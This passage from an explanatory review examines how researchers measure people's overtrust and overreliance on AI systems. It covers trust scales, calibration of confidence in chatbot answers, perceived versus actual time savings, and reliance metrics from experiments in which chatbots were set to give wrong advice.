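- whether the score belongs to the system alone or to people using it, and if so, which people
- the exact question that users answered, and what they knew about the tasks and the scoring.

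## How far do users' stated expectations differ from measured results?

The simplest way to find out what people expect of a machine is to ask them. Researchers either use a trust questionnaire or ask for an estimate, such as how often the machine is right or how much time it saves. Only an estimate can show how inflated an expectation is, because it is in the same units as the measured result.

### Trust questionnaires

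One of the most common trust questionnaires is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system, such as that it is reliable or deceptive, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher usually reverses the ratings of the negative statements and averages all twelve. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers about matching trust to capability and found this scale in 16 studies.

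A score of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire cannot by itself show overtrust. Suppose users give an average of 5 to a program that is right 70% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which would suggest that they trust it slightly too much. But the scale starts at 1, so 5 is only 67% of the way from the bottom to the top, which would suggest that they trust it slightly too little. There is no good reason to prefer either conversion, because nobody told the respondents that a point on the scale stands for a certain success rate. Some of the statements respondents rate, such as those about the system's integrity and their familiarity with it, do not concern success rates.

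Many newer trust scales ask separately about performance (how reliably the system works), process (how well the user understands its workings) and purpose (what its makers intended). The division can matter a good deal. Wischnewski and colleagues describe work by Esterwood and Robert in which attempts to repair trust after a machine's mistake, such as an apology, generally made people think better of the machine's benevolence and integrity but did not change their view of its abilities. A single average would have gone up, although people didn't expect the machine to perform any better. Yet few of the researchers in the review analyzed the parts separately. Even a separate performance score has no units, so it can't be compared with a success rate.

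Researchers also disagree about what the negative statements measure. According to *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), some researchers, including Jian and colleagues, regard distrust as the low end of trust, while others regard it as a separate attitude. If it is separate, someone can trust and distrust a car at once, and averaging their answers would make them look indifferent. Answers to negative statements tend to resemble one another, which seems to support the view that distrust is separate, but this may only reflect how people respond to negative wording. Walker and colleagues conclude that trust measured at a single point in time can be evaluated only by comparing it with trust in another system.

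In most of the studies in the review, researchers checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, and if so, called the trust calibrated. Others calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. Neither method can detect overtrust. If people estimate that three systems are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, when the true figures are 60%, 50% and 40%, they have ranked the systems correctly and the correlation is perfect, but every estimate is 30 points too high. In 18 papers, researchers instead compared people's behavior with the best possible behavior, a method with its own difficulties, which are discussed in the next section.

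Wischnewski and colleagues had already excluded studies that tried to raise or lower trust without considering what the system could do, so the 96 remaining papers were the ones most likely to measure overtrust well. That makes these weaknesses more serious. None of the papers reported a field study, and only two came from medicine, where many researchers had tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

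### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking users to estimate a system's success rate and subtracting the measured rate. If users estimate the probability that each answer is correct, researchers can also check whether they are more confident in right answers than wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

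Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Most answers came with an explanation. Participants seldom knew enough to judge the answers independently. On the multiple-choice questions, they also selected an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they selected the model's. When they selected a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

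The researchers compared these estimates with each model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true."

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by how confident people were in them. The calibration error is

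Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*p* − *a*|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number, *p* is the average stated probability in the group, and *a* is the share of its answers that were right. The sum runs over all groups, and zero is a perfect result. To measure discrimination, they took every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer got the higher probability) / (all pairs).

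Ties usually count as half a pair. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

Anna and Ben's expectations of the address-reading program show how the two measures differ. Anna expected 80% accuracy for every address. Her calibration error is zero, but her discrimination is 0.5 because she was equally confident in every answer. Ben expected 100% on neat addresses, where the program was right 96% of the time, and 80% on messy ones, where it was right 64% of the time. His calibration error is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10. The program gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ben was more confident in the right answer in 864 pairs and equally confident in both answers in 672. Counting each tie as half, his discrimination is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75.

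The table shows the results. "Adjusted wording" refers to explanations whose tone matched the model's own confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, adjusted wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (higher is better) | | | |
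| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, adjusted wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between people and models:

calibration gap = people's calibration error − model's calibration error

discrimination gap = model's discrimination − people's discrimination

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM 2 and 0.024 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gaps were 0.162, 0.144 and 0.188, respectively. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence contained useful information about which were right.

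The calibration gap compares people's confidence with the model's confidence, so it does not measure overtrust, because the model can be badly calibrated too. GPT-4o, for example, was somewhat underconfident. With adjusted wording, people's confidence in its answers was better calibrated than the model's, so the calibration gap became negative. Evidence of inflated expectations has to come from errors in people's own confidence. The calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but when Steyvers and colleagues plotted the answers, they found that errors on the multiple-choice questions came mainly from overconfidence. The average overestimate cannot be larger than the calibration error, so it was at most 26 points for GPT-3.5, 29 for PaLM 2 and 17 for GPT-4o.

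People's confidence depended heavily on how the models expressed themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were "not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure," and participants' confidence rose with each step. Across the three models, longer replies also made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

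Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording reflected its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of explanations worded "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. People's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error was 0.203, still a clear improvement. People recognized more of the doubtful answers but didn't know what to replace them with, so they didn't give more correct answers themselves.

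The size of the overestimates also depends on which questions people saw. The researchers wanted a similar number of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. This selection could explain much of people's overconfidence in GPT-4o. It explains little of their overconfidence in PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full set of multiple-choice questions and 50% of those in the experiment.

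All three models are old, and the numbers do not apply to current ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, users can overestimate its success rate by at most five percentage points. They can still be unable to tell which answers are wrong, so measuring that ability, called discrimination, may be more useful than measuring overestimation as models improve.

### Time saved on simple tasks

A person can be right to trust a chatbot's answers and still expect too much of it, for instance by overestimating how much time it will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The studies used 24 simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist, adding seven numbers or summarizing a short article, and a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

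In the largest study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them with and without AI. The researchers assigned another 1,001 people at random to do tasks alone or with the chatbot, and timed them. Yu and colleagues speak of a "speedup illusion" when

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI.

Participants also rated mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers made the same comparison for effort.

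| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected the chatbot to save them about 48 seconds more than it did. They judged their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They may have overlooked the work of using it, since they spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds dealing with the replies. They correctly expected the chatbot to require little effort, but overestimated how hard the tasks would be to do alone.

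The error doesn't seem to come from high expectations of help in general. When Yu and colleagues asked about help from a highly intelligent fellow participant, people expected to save only 11 seconds.

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance, and results varied widely between tasks. The chatbot saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added 41 seconds when people had to name the color made by mixing six others. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI.

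These times are for required use of a chat window, where everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt per task, even to add 27 and 56. Those who pasted in the instructions took 66 seconds on average, while those who wrote their own prompts took 102. A faster way to enter tasks would have saved more time with the same model. The study therefore measured what people and the chatbot achieved together, and it doesn't show that anyone overestimated how often GPT-4o would be right. All the tasks also took under five minutes to do alone, so the result is weak evidence about longer ones, where the time spent on a prompt matters less.

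Yu and colleagues mostly used different people for the predictions and the timed tasks, although 307 people took part in both. They kept the groups mostly separate because anyone who had already thought about a task would probably do it faster. This design is good enough for comparing averages, but it cannot show how common the illusion is. An average error of 48 seconds could mean that everyone was wrong by 48 seconds, or that half the people were wrong by 96 seconds and the rest were exactly right.

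People also used AI more than others said they would. In one study, 498 people who were free to choose used the chatbot for 47% of tasks, whereas the 600 people who made predictions had chosen AI for 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy," but 54% of those free to choose did. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own use of AI. They may be right, but they had asked how people would *prefer* to do each task, which is not quite a prediction. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as use, even if it was only out of curiosity or to check an answer.

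The remaining study randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone or fill in a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks, with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone did not use AI less than the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from the early use of AI. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

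Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate it and therefore use it more. Their experiment is good evidence that using AI for a few minutes leads people to use it more immediately afterward, but the increase could be mere habit. The evidence about expectations is weaker. Participants rated their agreement with a statement instead of giving an estimate in seconds, and they did so after the final tasks, in which the two groups had used AI to different extents.

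### Software developers' forecasts and memories

People might be expected to judge AI better in their own line of work, on tasks that take hours. A trial in early 2025 suggested otherwise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used a code editor called Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

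(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Measured task time rose by 19%, so their later estimate was 39 points too favorable. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these percentages correspond to a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80, and a measured time of 119. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, but even at 2%, the developers would have overestimated the benefit by 22 points.

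Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between how long the developers expected tasks to take and how long the tasks took, both with and without AI. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect completion times. Outside experts misjudged this even more. Economists forecast that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers forecast 38%.

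It is less clear why the developers kept their opinion after many hours of using the tools. They never did the same task twice, so they could not directly compare working with and without the tools. Some also said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. That would fit the results of Yu and colleagues, whose participants found tasks easier with the chatbot but hardly finished them sooner. Becker and colleagues considered whether the developers had traded speed for ease and found the evidence unclear.

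The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Its models are long out of date, and the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code that the developers already knew well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well save time on smaller or less familiar projects. The developers also reported their own times, although the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings.

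Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

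Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in the trial, for which METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. If a developer had expected AI to save 30% of their time, some or all of the 26-point gap between that and the measured 4% could come from the missing tasks rather than from an inflated expectation. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

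Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure only expectations. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR thinks value is the better measure, since people may use AI for tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an attractive dashboard for their data.

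These answers can't be compared with a measured value, but METR found some reasons to doubt the highest ones. Seven people answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their answers more accurate, or it may have made them too pessimistic. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

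The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they report then. At least one of the two must be wrong if they differ, but both could be too high even when they agree.

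## How do people's decisions reveal overreliance?

People's stated trust in a system only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' answers to a trust questionnaire and their agreement with an AI system's advice was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Researchers who want to measure overreliance therefore look at decisions. But a decision that matches the system's advice doesn't by itself show reliance, because the person might have made the same decision without it.

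### First answer, advice, final answer

The judge-advisor design records two answers to each question. The person (the "judge") first answers alone, then sees the advice of the machine (the "advisor") and gives a final answer, which may be the same. A researcher who knows the correct answer can then see whether the advice changed the person's answer and, if so, whether the change was for the better.

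Suppose Mia, a medical student, looks at 100 X-rays and says whether each one shows a broken bone. She then sees a program's answer and gives her final answer. In 50 cases, her first answer matches the program's, and she keeps it. Both are right in 45 of these cases and wrong in five. In another 40 cases, her first answer is wrong and the program's is right, and she switches in 30 of them. In the last ten, her first answer is right and the program's is wrong. She keeps her answer in four of these and switches in six.

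Two simple measures describe how much Mia goes along with the program:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all cases = 86 / 100 = 86%

switch rate = changes to the machine's answer / first answers that differed from it = 36 / 50 = 72%

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two that do. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people correct their mistake, out of those in which they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which people keep their correct answer, out of those in which they were first right and the AI was wrong. Mia's RAIR is 30 / 40 = 0.75, and her RSR is 4 / 10 = 0.40.

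Now suppose that Noah gives the same first answers as Mia and also switches 36 times, but always when the program is right.

| | Mia | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Switch rate | 72% | 72% |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Final answers that are right | 79 | 91 |

Mia and Noah look the same by their agreement and switch rates, although Noah gets 12 more X-rays right. RAIR and RSR show how well each of them tells good advice from bad. When Mia disagreed with the program, she switched to its answer in 75% of the cases where it was right and 60% of the cases where it was wrong, which is only slightly better than switching at random. Copying the program every time would have given her 85 right answers, so her low RSR does not show that she was foolish.

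### Three meanings of overreliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. They left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, which is based on the advice and the final answer. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the "dominance" view, which concerns a technology's power over its user's judgment. The table shows how each view labels the eight possible patterns of answers.

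| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Mia's cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
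| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The views differ most on the five cases in which Mia and the program made the same mistake. Under the traditional view, these count as overreliance, even though Mia made the mistake before she saw the advice. The appropriateness view excludes them, which is better for measuring how the advice changed her answers. However, excluding them can hide some of the program's influence, because Mia might have looked again and found her mistake if the program had not given the same answer.

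Under the dominance view, even the 30 cases in which Mia switched from a wrong answer to a right one count as overreliance. In this report, they do not, because switching served her goal.

Two studies can therefore report very different overreliance rates for people who behaved identically, depending on the formula they use. Mia's final answer was wrong in 11 of the 15 cases in which the program was wrong, so she accepted wrong advice 73% of the time. If researchers count only the cases in which she was right at first, she switched to the program's wrong answer in six of ten, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those six cases by all 50 initial disagreements, which gives 12%.

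Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, introduced the measures of dominance and illustrated them with four medical case studies. They use odds ratios, whose formulas Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) give in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The measure of harmful influence is

automation bias = [*d* / (*N* − *d*)] × [(*N* − *s*) / *s*],

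where *N* is the number of cases, *d* is how often the person dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and *s* is how often the person stuck to the right answer. For Mia, this is (6 / 94) × (96 / 4) = 1.53. A value above 1 means that wrong advice usually won when she had been right. The measure of rejected help is

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [*k* / (*N* − *k*)] × [(*N* − *c*) / *c*],

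where *k* is how often the person kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, and *c* is how often the advice corrected it. Mia's value is (10 / 90) × (70 / 30) = 0.26. A value below 1 means that correct advice usually won when she had been wrong.

These ratios contain much the same information as RAIR and RSR. Casolin and colleagues note that automation bias is above 1 when RSR is below 0.5, and detrimental algorithmic aversion is below 1 when RAIR is above 0.5. They preferred RAIR and RSR because these are easier to interpret. Automation bias is also undefined for someone who always gives in, because calculating it would require dividing by zero, while that person's RSR is zero.

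For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a seller values her car at $10,000, a program estimates $14,000 and she settles on $13,000, the weight is 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Like the agreement rate, the weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the car is worth $14,000, the advice reduced her error from $4,000 to $1,000, but if the car is worth $11,000, it increased her error from $1,000 to $2,000.

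### Measuring a group

Schemmer and colleagues calculated RAIR and RSR by pooling everyone's cases, which gives some people more influence than others. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, one who never accepts a correction and one who always does. If each initially makes one mistake that the AI could correct, the pooled RAIR is 1 / 2 = 0.50. If the participant who always accepts corrections initially makes two such mistakes, it rises to 2 / 3 = 0.67, although neither person has become more willing to accept corrections.

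Casolin and colleagues instead calculated the measures for each person and averaged them. This gives everyone equal weight but leaves little data per person. Their 274 participants each identified the birds in 12 pictures, with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. People were right about 60% of the time on their own, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, each would have had only about three chances to accept a correction and three to resist an error. Some had none, and the researchers gave them a neutral but arbitrary score of 50%.

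Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation averaged a RAIR of 41% and an RSR of 89%. They usually resisted wrong advice, but also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. The researchers had told them that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, which gave them reason to be cautious. Participants who also saw similar pictures with the important features highlighted as an explanation averaged a RAIR of 50% but an RSR of 73%, so they gave up right answers more often. Their final accuracy was 63%, compared with 67% for those without explanations.

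This caution may partly come from how the studies were designed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. In everyday use, people often see a machine's answer before they have one of their own, so these studies may understate how readily people follow a machine that answers first.

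Medical decisions show a similar attachment to first answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) presents measures of an AI's influence that go beyond how often people agree with it. In the study, the AI influenced decisions about X-rays most, while people who read MRI scans tended to stay with their first judgment, which limited how much the AI could help. Agreement scores alone missed these differences.

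Separating right from wrong advice also matters when researchers test a remedy, because if a system is usually right, people can raise their overall rate of appropriate reliance just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no sign that the explanations helped people recognize errors.

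### When people could say "I don't know"

RAIR and RSR classify answers as right or wrong, so they don't separately count people who would have admitted to not knowing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on such admissions, with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six hard questions about films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers randomly assigned who could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. They chose questions about visual details that are rarely described online, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. From the second experiment on, the advice consisted of wrong answers the model had given earlier.

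In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and kept the same amount if they declined.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know," without AI | "I don't know," with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
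|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were much more confident in their answers. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. When money was at stake, the averages were 74 and 38.

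Without money at stake, people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, rather than only replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record first answers, so they could not calculate RSR, but their last experiment allows a rough upper limit. Everyone in its AI groups saw wrong advice. If 27% of answers in the group without money at stake would have been right without that advice, and only 7% were right with it, the group's RSR was at most 7 / 27, or about 0.26. With money at stake, the limit is 14 / 27, or 0.52.

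Putting money at stake made people more careful, but those with AI still lost more than those without it. In the experiment with reminders, it reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about three cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no clear evidence of this.

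These results are strong evidence of overreliance in the experiment, but weaker evidence of inflated expectations, because participants never estimated how often the AI would be right. Some may have copied its answers because that was the easiest way to finish a questionnaire that paid £0.30, although their high confidence suggests that many believed the answers. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt that answering had become easier, or stopped thinking because the answer sounded fluent.

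The study contrasts its results with earlier research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an advisor's estimate (a weight of advice of about 0.33). The comparison is loose because some choices, such as between hairstyles, don't allow partial movement toward the advice, and many participants had no answer of their own to defend.

### "Cognitive surrender"

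Most people had little chance of noticing an error in Marcoccia and colleagues' questions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people could solve by thinking, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

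Across three experiments and a small additional online sample, 1,372 people worked on seven such puzzles. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Each answer came with a short explanation. GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters little because the researchers controlled which answers it gave.

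In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half the puzzles. They then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and their confidence did not clearly fall when the chatbot was faulty on more puzzles.

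Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender," meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They count it whenever someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot gave its wrong answer in 73% of cases. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 20%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%.

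The 73% probably overstates how often people surrendered in this sense. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make on their own, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought hard, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's would have separated these people from those the chatbot misled.

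The first experiment allows an estimate of the harm. Access to a faulty chatbot reduced the share of puzzles people solved by 14.3 percentage points, although they consulted it on only 52.8% of puzzles. If access made no difference when they didn't consult it, then in about 27% (14.3 / 52.8) of the cases where they did, wrong advice kept them from solving a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 80% rate at which they followed wrong answers.

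The chatbot also helped when it was right, so it could raise people's average score even though they usually accepted its errors. If it were right on half the puzzles, the results above imply that people with access would solve about 51% overall, compared with 46% for people working alone.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well they told right advice from wrong. In the third, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice.

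But rewards and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot. On one puzzle that each participant had to do alone, accuracy was 64% with rewards and feedback and 42% without. With a faulty chatbot available, it was 46% and 31%. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with rewards and feedback and by about 12 in the other group. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle alone. Still, the results show that people can reject more errors and lose just as much accuracy from bad advice, because they would also have done better alone.

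People who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The link with trust fits the idea that high expectations lead to overreliance, but participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

### From susceptibility to frequency

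Experiments with planted errors show how people react when a machine is wrong, but not how often it misleads them in normal use. Suppose people follow 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers. They will follow a wrong answer in 40 of every 100 consultations if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but in fewer than two if it is wrong 2% of the time. The 80% may also change with the error rate, since people may check less carefully when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

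How often people accept a chatbot's errors also depends on the kind of error. Shaw and Nave planted mistakes that people find convincing, but some real errors are easy to spot, such as when Dewey answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food. Others may be harder to catch than a wrong puzzle answer because they are buried in a long document. An experiment with one kind of error therefore can't establish a general rate of overreliance, even for the same people and the same chatbot.

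Participants also have less reason to check than many real users, and often less ability. Someone who uses a chatbot at work may lose a client over an error, and may also have time to look up the answer. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or online workers, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Most of the 22 asked questions with fixed right answers, and participants could accept or reject what the AI suggested, while a chatbot user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and ask again.

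To estimate how often overreliance occurs, researchers need the questions people really ask, the errors the system makes on them, and the checks people can carry out. Employers can get closer to these conditions by planting a few errors in ordinary work. The choice of system alone can greatly change the result, as the film questions show. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Someone who copied every answer from a model that got those five right would score 83%, far above the roughly 27% that most groups without AI achieved, and would accept one wrong answer instead of six.

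## When is it reasonable to follow a system that is sometimes wrong?

A patient who sees the best doctor in the world may still be unlucky and get worse. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) ask whether seeing that doctor was therefore inappropriate. Almost nobody would think so, but researchers who count every accepted error as overreliance judge people's use of machines by the same reasoning.

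Fok and Weld call reliance "outcome-graded" when it is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. Under this standard, identical decisions can be judged differently. If a bank follows an AI system's advice to lend to two applicants with the same details, its reliance is appropriate for the one who repays and inappropriate for the one who defaults. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which reliance is appropriate when the machine is likely to do better than the person. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

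Whether it is reasonable to follow a system depends partly on what the person knows about when it fails. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A beginner who knows only that it usually works has no reason to override it.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the research. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who classify the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed the AI too much.

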